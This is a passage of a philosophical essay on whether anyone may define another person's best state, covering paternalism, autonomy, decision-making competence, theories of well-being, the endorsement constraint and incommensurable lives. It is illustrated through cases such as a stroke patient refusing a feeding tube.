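# Whether anyone may define the best state for another person: paternalism, autonomy and authority over one's own good

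## What it means to define the best state for another person

Parents, doctors, guardians and governments all act on views about what would be good for others. Two branches of moral philosophy address whether, and how far, they may do so. The theory of well-being concerns what makes a life go well for the person living it, and the ethics of paternalism concerns interference with people for their own good. The best-known case against such interference is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The word "paternalism" came into use later in that century. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) traces the present debate to a dispute in the 1960s between the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the judge Patrick Devlin over whether the law should punish private homosexual acts between consenting adults.

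### A patient who says no

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) describes Bob, who is in hospital after a stroke. Bob needs minor surgery to place a feeding tube, without which he will not get enough nutrition to survive. His doctor tells him that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial. Bob understands this but refuses because he does not think the operation is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor should not operate, even if she thinks the tube would be good for Bob. She may still try to persuade him.

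The doctor can do three things here. She can judge that the tube would be best for Bob, which is a belief, true or false, that she can hold without saying anything. She can also make the tube her goal, in which case she will come back tomorrow with a clearer explanation, ask what worries him, and perhaps bring in a patient who has lived with a tube for years. Or she can impose it by operating over his refusal. To define someone's best state is to do the second of these, to decide which condition of their life would be best for them and adopt it as a goal.

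None of these acts entails the others. A friend may judge that Bob is making a terrible mistake and think it none of his business. A nurse may work towards a goal because it is in the care plan, while privately believing it is wrong for the patient. A hospital may impose treatment out of fear of a lawsuit, without any view about what is good for the patient. Someone who imposes treatment also need not be indifferent to the patient's refusal. Groll imagines a doctor who takes Bob's refusal very seriously, weighs it against the benefits of the tube, decides that the benefits outweigh it and operates. He also points out that she could not avoid the charge of paternalism by keeping Bob uninformed and operating before he had formed any view.

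### Well-being, moral goodness and choice

A claim about what is best for Bob is a claim about his well-being, the term philosophers use for what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means. A feeding tube is good for what it brings, while pleasure and friendship are more plausible candidates for things that are good in themselves. Health may be one part of well-being, as Roger Crisp allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, but it is hardly the only one. Hedonist, desire and objective-list theories disagree about what else belongs. How well a person is doing at present may also differ from how well her life goes as a whole, so anyone who speaks of a "best state" needs to say which period they mean.

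Being good for someone is different from being morally good. Crisp's example is a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good, and its effects may be good for the people who receive it, but whether giving it is good for the donor is an open question. The same distinction applies to reasons for interfering with people. Someone might stop another person from doing wrong because wrongdoing will make her life go worse. But if he does it to make her a better person, whether or not her life goes better, he is not pursuing her well-being.

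What a person chooses is a third thing, because people care about much besides themselves. Suppose Bob had refused the tube to spare his daughter years of nursing him. His refusal would show a lot about what he cares about but little about what is good for him. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* builds on this difference, proposing that an informed person should decide for herself which of her concerns get the weight due to her in moral deliberation, even if they lie outside her own well-being. If that is right, a helper could know exactly what is good for Bob and still be helping him with something he had not asked for help with.

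### Paternalism and its varieties

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something when

- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- she does it without the other's consent;
- she does it only because she believes it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote his interests, values or good.

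Operating on Bob meets all three, but arguing with him honestly does not, because it takes nothing away from his liberty. Dworkin counts lying to him and hiding information he has a right to as clear cases of interference.

Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to specify. He gives the example of a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and so leaves the money to another, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The father is surely treating the first child as unable to look after himself, but that child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to say which liberty he has lost. The word "only" in the last condition is also hard to apply, because a law can protect several people at once. A law against drunk driving, for example, protects both the driver and everyone else on the road. Grill reports that some philosophers respond to such mixed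 cases by applying the label "paternalistic" to reasons for acting instead of to acts or policies. On their approach, the law itself is neither paternalistic nor non-paternalistic, but a legislator who defends it by pointing to the driver's own safety is giving a paternalistic reason.

*Soft* paternalists would interfere only with choices that are not voluntary or not informed, while *hard* paternalists would sometimes override voluntary, informed choices too. In the standard example, which comes from Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version he speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, she must let him, even if he means to die, whereas a hard paternalist thinks she may sometimes keep holding him back.

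*Weak* paternalism allows interference only with a person's means to his own ends, while *strong* paternalism also allows interference with the ends themselves. Suppose a motorcyclist rides without a helmet. If he values his safety most but has misjudged the risk, a weak paternalist may make him wear one. If he knows the risk and prefers to feel the wind in his hair, only a strong paternalist may do so, and she has to maintain that his preference is itself irrational or mistaken.

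The two distinctions are different but easily confused, and Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, notes that some writers use "soft" for what Dworkin calls "weak". A driver might know the accident figures and value her safety above her comfort, yet leave her seatbelt off because she cannot be bothered. Forcing her to buckle up is weak paternalism because it serves her own end, but it is also hard paternalism if her choice is voluntary. Feinberg's tests for a voluntary choice, as Begon lists them, include freedom from coercion, knowledge of the relevant facts, an undisturbed emotional state, sound reasoning and careful consideration. Few decisions pass all of them completely, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree.

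Operating on Bob would be hard paternalism, since he understands the choice and has made it. Whether it would also be strong paternalism depends on why he thinks the risk is too great, which Groll's story leaves open. The surgeon would be correcting his means if he wants above all to go on living, but his ends if he minds surgery more than an early death.

### Autonomy and competence

The usual explanation of why Bob's doctor must not operate is that she has to respect his autonomy, meaning his governing of his own life. This is true on most views but rather unhelpful, because "autonomy" has several meanings. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), credits Feinberg with distinguishing four: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. The ideal is roughly the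 condition at its fullest, so there are three senses to distinguish.

As a *capacity*, autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's desires and values and to act on those one accepts. It comes in degrees, and a person can lack it in just one part of life. Christman mentions addicted smokers, who run the rest of their lives well but cannot control this habit, although nobody is stopping them from quitting. Autonomy therefore differs from freedom, if freedom means only the absence of constraints. As a *valuable condition*, autonomy is actually directing one's own life. Many philosophers since Mill have counted this condition as part of well-being, and others, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, value it because it reliably leads to well-being. As a *right*, autonomy is a claim that other people not interfere. Some writers ground this right in a person's potential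 for self-government or in her dignity, so that she has it even if she exercises the capacity badly.

If the surgeon operated despite Bob's refusal, Bob would keep his autonomy as a capacity, since he could think and choose as well as before. He would lose some of it as a condition, because an important event in his life would have gone against his will. If living by his own decisions is part of Bob's good, this loss must be weighed against the years of life that the tube would give him, and it might be the smaller of the two. But if Bob has a right to refuse, showing that he would be better off with the tube does not give the surgeon permission to insert it. "It would violate his autonomy" may therefore be a claim about what is good for Bob or about what others owe him, and a person can accept either claim while rejecting the other.

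In medicine, Bob's refusal binds his doctor only if Bob is *competent*, meaning able to understand and weigh the decision at hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, most theorists agree that this requires four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. Appreciation, the least obvious of these, can be missing even when a patient understands the facts. For example, an elderly woman with gangrene may accurately repeat that her surgeons want to amputate her feet and that she could die without the operation, but then talk about what she will do once her feet have healed, because she does not believe that the facts apply to her.

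Competence is judged separately for each decision, so the same patient may be able to choose her meals but not her surgery. The abilities it requires come in degrees, but the judgment has to be yes or no, because somebody must have the final say. Most theorists think this judgment should depend on how a patient decides, not on what she decides. A patient who has spent years on dialysis and chooses to stop, knowing that she will die, may therefore be competent. Similarly, in English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes capacity and provides that an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks it. Under section 3, inability to decide includes being unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information.

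Some theorists would require greater decision-making ability from a patient who refuses a safe, life-saving treatment than from one who accepts it, because a mistaken refusal would do far more harm. Critics reply that higher stakes do not reduce a person's abilities. On the first view, Bob's refusal needs closer scrutiny than his consent would have. He still seems to pass, and Groll contrasts him with Carl, who needs the same tube and rejects it just as firmly. Carl is confused about where he is, has a poor grasp of the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. Someone else will have to decide for Carl but not for Bob, even though Bob's competent decision may well be a bad one.

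### Four claims in one sentence

"No one may define another person's best state" sounds like a single thesis. It bundles at least four:

- **Attitudes.** A person's good depends on her own attitudes.
- **No single best.** There is no one state that is best for her.
- **Knowledge.** Other people cannot know what is best for her.
- **Right.** Other people have no right to decide it.

Any one of these could be true while the other three are false, as an example of each will show.

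Even if a person's good depends entirely on his attitudes, someone else could know what is best for him and be permitted to bring it about. Suppose that Bob's good consists wholly in getting what he most wants, and that what he wants most, by a wide margin, is to see his granddaughter married in the spring. His wife knows this, and she knows that he will not live until spring without the tube. Suppose also that people have no special right over their own lives, so that anyone who can secure Bob's good may do so. Then his wife knows the best state for him and may have the doctor bring it about. Dependence on attitudes also does not guarantee that a person decides what counts as good for her. Hedonists tie her good to her pleasure, but the Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) points out that, on their theory, pleasure is good for her whatever she thinks of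 it.

Even if certain things are good for people regardless of their attitudes, and everyone can recognise them, there may be no fact about how they compare. A young woman could become a musician or a doctor, where each life would contain great goods and neither is better, but they are not exactly equal. T. M. Scanlon has doubted that any theory will explain how to compare the elements of a good life. Crisp answers that people do compare them, for instance when a well-paid job would take them far from their friends. If Scanlon is right, there may be no best state for the young woman's parents to aim at. But they may know as much about the options as she does, and if she has no right to choose, they could pick one for her. They could also rule out the many lives that are clearly worse than both, just as people can know that starvation is bad for Bob even if no single state is best for him.

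A hypothetical man who needs long stretches of solitude to do well illustrates the knowledge claim. These stretches are good for him whether he likes them or not, and exactly one pattern of life suits him best, but the only evidence for this lies in memories and sensations that he cannot put into words. Others would have every right to arrange his life if they knew how. They should leave him alone only because they do not know how, and that reason would no longer hold if they found out. Their ignorance does not imply that the man himself knows what is best for him.

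Bob's case is enough to illustrate the claim about rights. Suppose there is one best outcome for him, it is good for him whatever he feels about it, and his doctor knows all this for certain. Many people will still say that she may not operate. Feinberg called the right at issue personal sovereignty. In a passage that Arneson quotes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), he says that the person whose life it is must decide "for better or worse", which concedes that the person may get it wrong.

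The claims also count against different acts. If others cannot know what is best for Bob, the doctor should not be confident that she knows, even in private. If Bob merely has the right to decide, she may be confident and try to persuade him, but she may not operate without his consent. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, draws a related distinction between two liberal arguments against paternalism. One is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run, or less good than a strict ban would. The other is that it violates a right of autonomy, whether or not its consequences are bad. Facts about how interference turns out can refute only the first argument.

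The claims are logically independent, but they still bear on one another. If a person's good depends on her attitudes, she will often have better evidence about it than a stranger has, which gives the knowledge claim some support. If governing her own life is part of her good, anyone who takes over the decision takes away some of the good he meant to promote, and it becomes harder to tell from her health or income whether she is better off. Mill combined several such considerations, holding that each person knows her own interest best, that making choices develops character, and that individuality is itself an element of well-being. Hart replied, as Grill recounts, that people often act on passing desires, under inner compulsion or other people's manipulation, and with too little thought for the consequences. This challenges Mill's claim about knowledge, but someone who thinks that Bob has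 a right to decide for better or worse can accept all of it, provided that Bob's own refusal is voluntary.

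## Whether something can be good for a person who rejects it

Bob could easily be wrong about the feeding tube, because whether it would get him what he cares about depends partly on medical facts his doctor knows better. A mistake about what is good in itself would be stranger. Suppose a woman has had friends, understands what friendship involves and now wants no part of it. Objectivists about well-being think friendship may still be good for her, because they hold that some things are good or bad for a person whatever her attitudes to them. Subjectivists hold that what is good for a person depends wholly on her own attitudes. They would say that if none of this woman's attitudes favour friendship, it is not good for her in itself, though friends might still be useful to her, for example by helping her move house.

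### Three kinds of theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into the three kinds that Derek Parfit distinguished in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). On *hedonistic* theories, the best life for a person is the one in which she is happiest. On *desire-fulfilment* theories, it is the one that best fulfils her desires. On *objective list* theories, certain things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them.

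How far hedonism makes a person's good depend on her attitudes depends on what pleasure is. If it is a distinctive agreeable sensation, someone could have a great deal of it and not care. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, points out that hedonism would then be an objectivist theory. Parfit did not believe in such a sensation, because he could find no quality common to quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy. He thought these pleasures are alike only in that people want them while they have them. He built a version of hedonism on this idea, *preference-hedonism*, which holds that mental states are good for a person to the extent that she wants to be in them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A preference-hedonist can agree that Freud's life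 went better that way. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a distinctive sensation has to say that a doctor who secretly gave him the drug would have done him good.

The simplest desire theory is too broad, because it implies that fulfilling any of a person's desires makes her life go better. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of him again. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He therefore considers the success theory, which counts only a person's desires about her own life. Unlike preference-hedonism, this theory allows for harms that she never notices. If she strongly wants not to be deceived by other people, being deceived is bad for her even if she never finds out.

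Parfit's sample list of objective goods includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His bad things include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. A person's attitudes do not determine what goes on the list, but some items involve attitudes, since nobody can be a friend to people she cares nothing about. So an objectivist can admit that nobody could give the friendless woman a friendship unless she cared about the other person, but he will still say that she is missing something.

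### Whether a person decides what is good for her

Michael Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that most hedonist and desire theories do not leave a person's good up to her, though it is natural to think they do. The earlier version of his paper, from the Happier Lives Institute, gives the example of a painter who is poor, constantly rejected and miserable. She would be happier as an accountant, but she emphatically judges that the painter's life is better for her. A hedonist must say that she is wrong.

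Desire theories can also imply that something is good for a person who rejects it. In one of Parfit's cases, someone injects you with an addictive drug, and from now on you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and you will always have a supply. If your well-being is the sum of your fulfilled desires, weighted by their intensity, whoever injected you has made your life better. You may protest that you never wanted to be an addict, but thousands of strong desires outweigh that fairly mild one. Parfit considered ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony would prefer not to have her desire for the agony to stop, so the revised theory would imply that agony is not bad for her. He found it more plausible to count only *global* desires, which concern one's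 life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole, and your preference not to be an addict is one of these.

Some desire theorists hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed and rational. Plant says this view does not let her decide what is good for her either, because it relies on the desires of a hypothetical person, who may want to go to the opera when she does not.

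Plant concludes that a person decides what is good for her only if a global desire theory is true. He also thinks that this theory is the same as the life-satisfaction theory, on which well-being consists in a person's overall judgement of how her life is going. He argues that she can judge this only by comparing the life she has with the life she wants. The theories seem to differ about a woman who is delighted with her marriage and does not know that her husband is unfaithful. She is satisfied, but she lacks something she wants very much. Plant answers that either theory can be stated with or without a requirement that her beliefs be true. L. W. Sumner, the leading life-satisfaction theorist, discounts satisfaction that would not survive better information. This answer does not quite show that the theories are the same, because Parfit's global theory also counts what a person would prefer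 if she knew the facts and had lived differently, so it does not rely only on her own judgement of how she is doing.

Plant uses "subjectivism" only for the view that a person decides what makes her life go well, which he argues is implausible. Suppose that yesterday you decided that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, and conclude that your life could not be going worse. On the life-satisfaction theory you are right both times, although only your opinion of your life has changed. The theory also implies that anyone can have the best possible life just by adopting standards she already meets, without finding a better job or falling in love.

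An obvious reply is that people cannot change what matters to them at will. Plant answers with the example of a man who grew up in a deeply religious family, is gay, and cannot stop believing that his actions are wrong, although he would like to. If this ingrained belief determines how well his life is going, then it is going badly and he cannot control that. If what he thinks on reflection determines it, then he can apparently pick any standard he likes, which is the same problem as in the King of England example.

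This is a good reason to give up the idea that people decide what is good for them as they decide where to go on holiday, but a weaker reason to give up subjectivism in the usual, wider sense. A subjectivist can say that a person's good depends on what she loves, even though she doesn't control what she loves. He must still explain which attitudes count when they conflict, as the gay man's do.

Plant's other objection is that infants, many animals and some people with cognitive disabilities cannot judge their lives as a whole. If well-being consists in such judgements, setting fire to a dog does not make it worse off. Sumner says that every sentient creature counts, but a dog can suffer without having considered how its life is going. Asking how the dog would judge its life if it could does not help, because the judgement would be that of a cleverer creature, and the same method could be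 used to find out what is good for Mount Everest. This objection, too, mostly affects theories that require an assessment of one's whole life. Dogs have desires, so a theory that counts ordinary desires can explain why fire is bad for them.

### Railton's engagement condition

Subjectivism gets much of its appeal from a more modest claim. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Peter Railton held that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must be connected to what he "would find in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if he were rational and aware. Railton thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good to suppose that it might fail to engage him in any such way.

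Heathwood supports this with the case of Henry, who reads a philosophy book that recommends knowledge as one of the basic goods of life. Henry follows the advice by working through an entomology textbook, and he learns a vast amount about insects. He does not care about any of it and never will, and it has no practical use for him. Most people will probably say that he has not benefited. An objectivist could take knowledge off the list of basic goods, but Heathwood would then raise the case of someone who moves to a state with fewer laws to have more freedom and finds that she does not care about that either.

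Railton's condition is weaker than subjectivism, however. It requires that a person's good be able to attract him, but leaves open what makes it good. An objective list theorist can accept the condition in full, because, as Parfit noticed, he could say that anyone who knew all the relevant facts, including the facts about what is good for him, would want the things on the list. He and the subjectivist will agree that people do not want others to deceive them, but he thinks this is because deception is bad for them, while the subjectivist thinks deception is bad for them because they do not want it. The words "rational and aware" also allow something to be good for the actual Henry because a better-informed Henry would be drawn to it, though such idealised selves have difficulties of their own. Railton's full theory relies on an idealised self. Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information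 Analysis of Non-Moral Value* presents it as the view that a thing is good for a person if his fully informed and rational self would want him to desire it.

John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics but still prefers to count grass. Counting engages him, so it meets Railton's condition, but if that condition is only necessary, counting may still not be good for him. Desire theorists have to say that it is good for him, and some, including Rawls, accept this. Heathwood suggests that this is easier to accept once we remember that calling the life good for him does not mean calling it admirable, excellent or useful. Objectivists answer that no parent would want such a life for a child. That may be true, but parents also want their children to be admirable, so their reluctance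 shows little about what is good for the child.

People tend to confuse the question of whether counting grass does this man much good with the question of whether mathematics would do him more, given that every minute of it would bore him. Someone can doubt that counting grass does him much good and also think that a life of resented mathematics would be no better.

The experience machine is a harder test of Railton's condition. Robert Nozick imagined a device that would give its user whatever experiences she liked, so that she could seem to write a great novel while lying in a laboratory. Hedonists have to say that a sufficiently pleasant life on the machine would be excellent for her, even if she had begged not to be plugged in. Many people find this impossible to believe. Desire theorists can say that she wants to write a novel and does not write one on the machine. Railton's condition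 is harder to apply, because the life on the machine does not engage her when she considers it from outside but engages her completely once she is plugged in and believes that the novel is real. The condition gives no clear answer unless it specifies when to consult her and how much she should know. Plant makes a similar point about life satisfaction, which the machine could also produce, unless one adds Sumner's requirement that the satisfaction survive her learning the truth.

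### Goods for people who do not care about them

Objectivists have better cases than the grass-counter. Heathwood discusses one from Thomas Nagel, in which a brain injury leaves an intelligent man in the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. The man does not mind his condition, yet most people think something terrible has happened to him, and not only to his family.

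Subjectivists can point out that, before the injury, the man presumably did not want to live like this. But past desires do not always seem to count. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. Hardly anyone thinks he should jump for the sake of his earlier wishes. A subjectivist therefore needs a reason to count the injured man's old desires but not the skydiver's. Perhaps the reason is that the skydiver changed his mind, whereas the injured man lost the mental capacities his old desires required. This is not unreasonable, but it makes the man's present good depend on attitudes he can no longer have or even understand.

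Perfectionism offers a more positive account. It is the objectivist view that a good human life consists in developing and exercising valuable human capacities, such as those for knowledge and rational action. Whether governments should promote such a life is a separate question. The perfectionist Thomas Hurka, surveying candidate goods in *value theory* (2014), sees an "immense variety" of plausible intrinsic values and doubts that they all reduce to a single fundamental one. If he is right, the search for one attitude behind everything worth having looks less promising. A conclusion about well-being requires a further step, since a thing can be good in itself without being good for the person who has it. Heathwood's example is a beautiful object that nobody will ever see.

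Richard Arneson defends an objective list of things that are good for people whatever they think of them. Richard Kraut is more guarded. He thinks a person flourishes by developing and enjoying her mental, social, emotional and physical powers, so someone who didn't enjoy using them would not be flourishing. Kraut could say both that Henry has gained little or nothing from his insects and that a life spent counting grass leaves too many human powers unused.

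Parfit ended with a similar compromise. He suggested that what is good for a person may be to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and that neither half is worth much alone. On this view, a person can prevent something from being good for her by not caring about it, but she cannot make it good just by wanting it. Hedonists argue that if knowledge or love would be worth nothing to a person who gets no enjoyment from it and has no wish for it to continue, all the value must be in the enjoyment. As Parfit pointed out, this assumes that the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts.

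The compromise fits Henry and the grass-counter better than either pure view does. But Parfit adds that pleasure in many other kinds of object has no value, which seems to deny value to the pleasure of a warm bath. The contented patient is also a problem for the compromise, because he has neither half of the good and wants neither. A defender would have to say that his condition is a misfortune because he lacks both, which implies that a person can be badly off for lack of something she does not care about at all. That would be true of the friendless woman too, even if friendship could not help her until she began to want it.

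### Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who set out the three conditions for paternalism) used a veto of this kind against paternalists. According to his *endorsement constraint*, nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. A government can force an atheist to pray, but on this view the prayer adds no religious value to her life. Ronald Dworkin concluded that coercing people into better lives is self-defeating. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) quotes Will Kymlicka's statement of the idea: "No life goes better by being led from the outside."

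Hurka replies, as Sládeček reports, that the constraint can mean two things. It may mean that an activity has no value at all for someone who does not endorse it. Hurka calls this absurd, and Sládeček illustrates the point with Kafka, Wittgenstein and Francis Bacon, who held back extraordinary work because they were dissatisfied with it. These examples are weaker than they look, because a novel can be a masterpiece without having made the novelist's life any better, and whether Kafka himself gained from writing what he thought was a failure is what the two sides disagree about.

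Alternatively, the constraint may mean only that endorsement adds value. That is much easier to believe, but it does not rule out coercion. Suppose that reading Shakespeare is worth ten units to a person who sees no point in it and fifteen to one who does, while watching a reality show is worth two units without endorsement and four with it. A viewer who endorses only the show gets four units if left alone and ten if someone pushes her into reading Shakespeare, even if she complains throughout. Hurka accepts mild coercion on such grounds. Sládeček objects that pressure from the state is not legitimate in the way that pressure from family and friends can be, and that harsh coercion expresses disrespect for people's capacity to run their own lives. Both points may well be right, but they concern what the state owes the viewer and do not show that she would have been better off with the show.

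The timing of endorsement is a problem even for people who accept the strong reading. A girl whose parents make her practise the violin may hate it at ten and be grateful at thirty. Ronald Dworkin conceded that paternalism can improve a life if the person comes to endorse it. But later gratitude is weak evidence that it did. Parfit describes an evening on which he could go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and would never regret either choice. If his not regretting an option showed that it was better, each would be better than the other. The violinist might have been just as glad of a childhood full of football. Parfit's remedy is to compare how strongly a person would favour each alternative if she had lived it. This helps in principle, but the violinist's parents can observe only one of the two lives. People can also come to reject what they once endorsed. Plant imagines an old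 man who has turned puritanical and condemns his happy, hard-partying student days, although he endorsed them wholeheartedly at the time.

Worse, a benefactor could produce the endorsement himself. If brainwashing her were allowed, any sufficiently thorough imposition could become a benefit. Ronald Dworkin therefore did not count endorsement obtained by damaging a person's ability to judge for herself, and Sumner similarly requires that her satisfaction be free of manipulation. The hard cases lie between brainwashing and free reflection. Sládeček discusses girls from a traditional community who come to accept that higher education is not for them. Nobody has used physical force, but they face estrangement from their families if they refuse. He thinks a state may widen their options and criticise the tradition, but may not penalise those who know the alternatives and still choose the traditional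 life. This seems sensible, but few people's convictions are freer of social pressure than these girls' are. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) argues against Ronald Dworkin that people often hold fairly unreflective convictions, that the law inevitably helps to shape them, and that his limits on later endorsement are arbitrary. The last charge goes too far, because some limit is clearly needed to stop manipulators from justifying what they do by producing the endorsement themselves, though it is still difficult to say where manipulation starts.

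Some things benefit people who never consider whether to endorse them. A man may have a friend who has been quietly loyal to him for thirty years, and never think about it. On a strict reading of the constraint, this loyalty has not in itself made his life better. The constraint could instead count anything he would endorse on reflection. But he may be like Fred Feldman's happy-go-lucky character, who never assesses his life and would be dissatisfied if he did. It seems odd to say that his life is going badly because of thoughts he is not having. A more promising revision is to require only that he not reject the thing. This lets the friend's loyalty count, and it covers infants and animals, who cannot endorse anything in the required sense. But it also allows many things to improve people's lives without their having any view of them.

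### From subjectivism to a ban on paternalism

Many people who reject paternalism seem to reason from subjectivism. Written out, the argument might go like this:

1. What is good for a person depends wholly on her own attitudes.
2. She knows her attitudes, and how to satisfy them, better than anyone else does.
3. So interfering with her choices will not make her life go better.
4. Nobody may interfere with a person for her own good unless it will make her life go better.
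5. So nobody may interfere with a person for her own good.

The fourth premise is fairly plausible, since paternalism that does not help is hard to justify. The problem is earlier in the argument, because knowing what one wants is not enough to get it. The argument must also assume that a person acts on what she knows, which is not true of a driver who values her safety but cannot be bothered to wear her seatbelt.

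The second premise is not true of everyone either, even if subjectivism is correct. Someone may be eager to eat a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, which she is allergic to. A friend who knows this, and knows how much she dislikes being ill, can tell that taking away the plate will satisfy more of her desires than it frustrates. On the success theory, a person can even be wrong about how his own life has gone. Parfit imagines an exile who wanted above all to be a good parent and can never learn what became of his children. The upbringing he gave them ruined their lives. His life has failed by his own standard, and people who live near his children know more about this than he does.

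The argument hardly depends on its first premise. The conclusion would still follow if one replaced that premise with "knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for her whatever she thinks of them", provided that she was the best judge of how to get those things and acted on her judgement. Subjectivism supports the conclusion only if it makes the second premise more likely to be true.

On some subjectivist theories, interference is a good idea. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, then injecting someone with a drug that creates new desires, and then fulfilling them, benefits that person. If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, then, as Plant observes, governments might do better to encourage people to think well of their present circumstances than to make them richer. A subjectivist can object that most people do not want anyone to inject them or try to change their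 standards. But other desires can outweigh the desire to be left alone. When it is a person's strongest desire, the subjectivist has good reason to leave her alone, for as long as it remains so.

Even the endorsement constraint gives Bob limited protection. It applies only to what makes a life better in itself, and a feeding tube is a means to other things. If the tube would let him see his granddaughter married, which he would endorse, the doctor can accept the constraint and still say that operating would improve his life. The same is true of seatbelts and most medicines. The constraint counts against forcing on Bob a kind of life he thinks worthless, and so against strong paternalism rather than weak.

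Objectivists can oppose every kind of imposition. Liberty and dignity are on Parfit's list, so taking them away harms people even if they don't mind. Their theory also allows that competent people have a right to decide for themselves. An objectivist can think that the woman who wants no friends is missing one of the best things in life, tell her so, and keep inviting her to dinner, without thinking that anyone may force her to come.

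## Whether there is a single best state to define

People who agree about which things are good for someone can still disagree about which life would be best for her. Parfit's list contains several goods but no rate for trading one against another. Desire theories leave a similar gap when a person wants two things and neither desire is definitely stronger. To define her best state, a helper needs a ranking of the lives open to her that puts one at the top, and there may be no such ranking.

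### Optimal and maximal lives

In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) distinguishes two meanings of "best". An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option is not optimal if it is unranked against another, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

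Suppose a young woman could lead any of three lives, which differ in how much achievement and closeness to other people they contain. The last three columns show each life's overall score if achievement has weight *w* and closeness has weight 1 − *w*.

| Life | Achievement | Closeness | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
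| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C is worse than A and B in both achievement and closeness, so nobody who wants her to have more of these goods should recommend it. Without a fixed rate of exchange between the two goods, neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, so both are maximal and neither is optimal. If the goods are weighted, A scores 4 + 5*w* and B scores 9 − 5*w*, so A is better only if *w* is greater than 0.5. At 0.5 they tie, and both are optimal.

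A mother who thinks A is best for her daughter and a father who thinks B is best may agree on every fact about the two lives but disagree about how much achievement should count against closeness. Whichever parent prevails will have chosen the daughter's weights for her. These weights may not need to be exact. A range of 0.6 to 0.8 for her weight on achievement is enough to make A better, but a range of 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the two lives unranked.

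Using weights assumes that the value of a life is a weighted sum of its scores. At equal weights, a life that scored 6.5 on both goods would tie with A and B. But if the value of a life is the product of its scores, because achievement is worth little to a lonely person, the balanced life is worth 42.25 and the other two are worth 36 each.

Clear verdicts become rarer as the number of goods increases. If lives scored independently on each good, one of two randomly chosen lives would beat the other on both of two goods half the time, but on all of five goods only one time in sixteen. Real goods are not independent, since healthy people find it easier to work and to see their friends, so clear verdicts must be more common than that. But comparing whole lives still involves a great many goods.

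### Careers, desserts and small improvements

A and B may have no definite ranking, even for someone with full information about both. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a well-known example from Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so they are not equal either. Similarly, raising life A's achievement score from 9 to 9.2 improves it without making it clearly better than B, which still has more closeness.

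In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang makes the argument with desserts to rule out ignorance as the explanation. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on how things taste to you now, so you are not missing any information. This is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, where nobody has that kind of authority over how the alternatives compare. For careers, Chang has to rely on the claim that people can be "practically certain" that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equally good.

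A and B are hard to rank because each is much better than the other in one respect, and no further consideration settles which difference is greater. The lack of a common unit does not explain the difficulty. Sen points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, although nobody measures the two in the same unit. Chang adds that a lifetime's achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of pie does.

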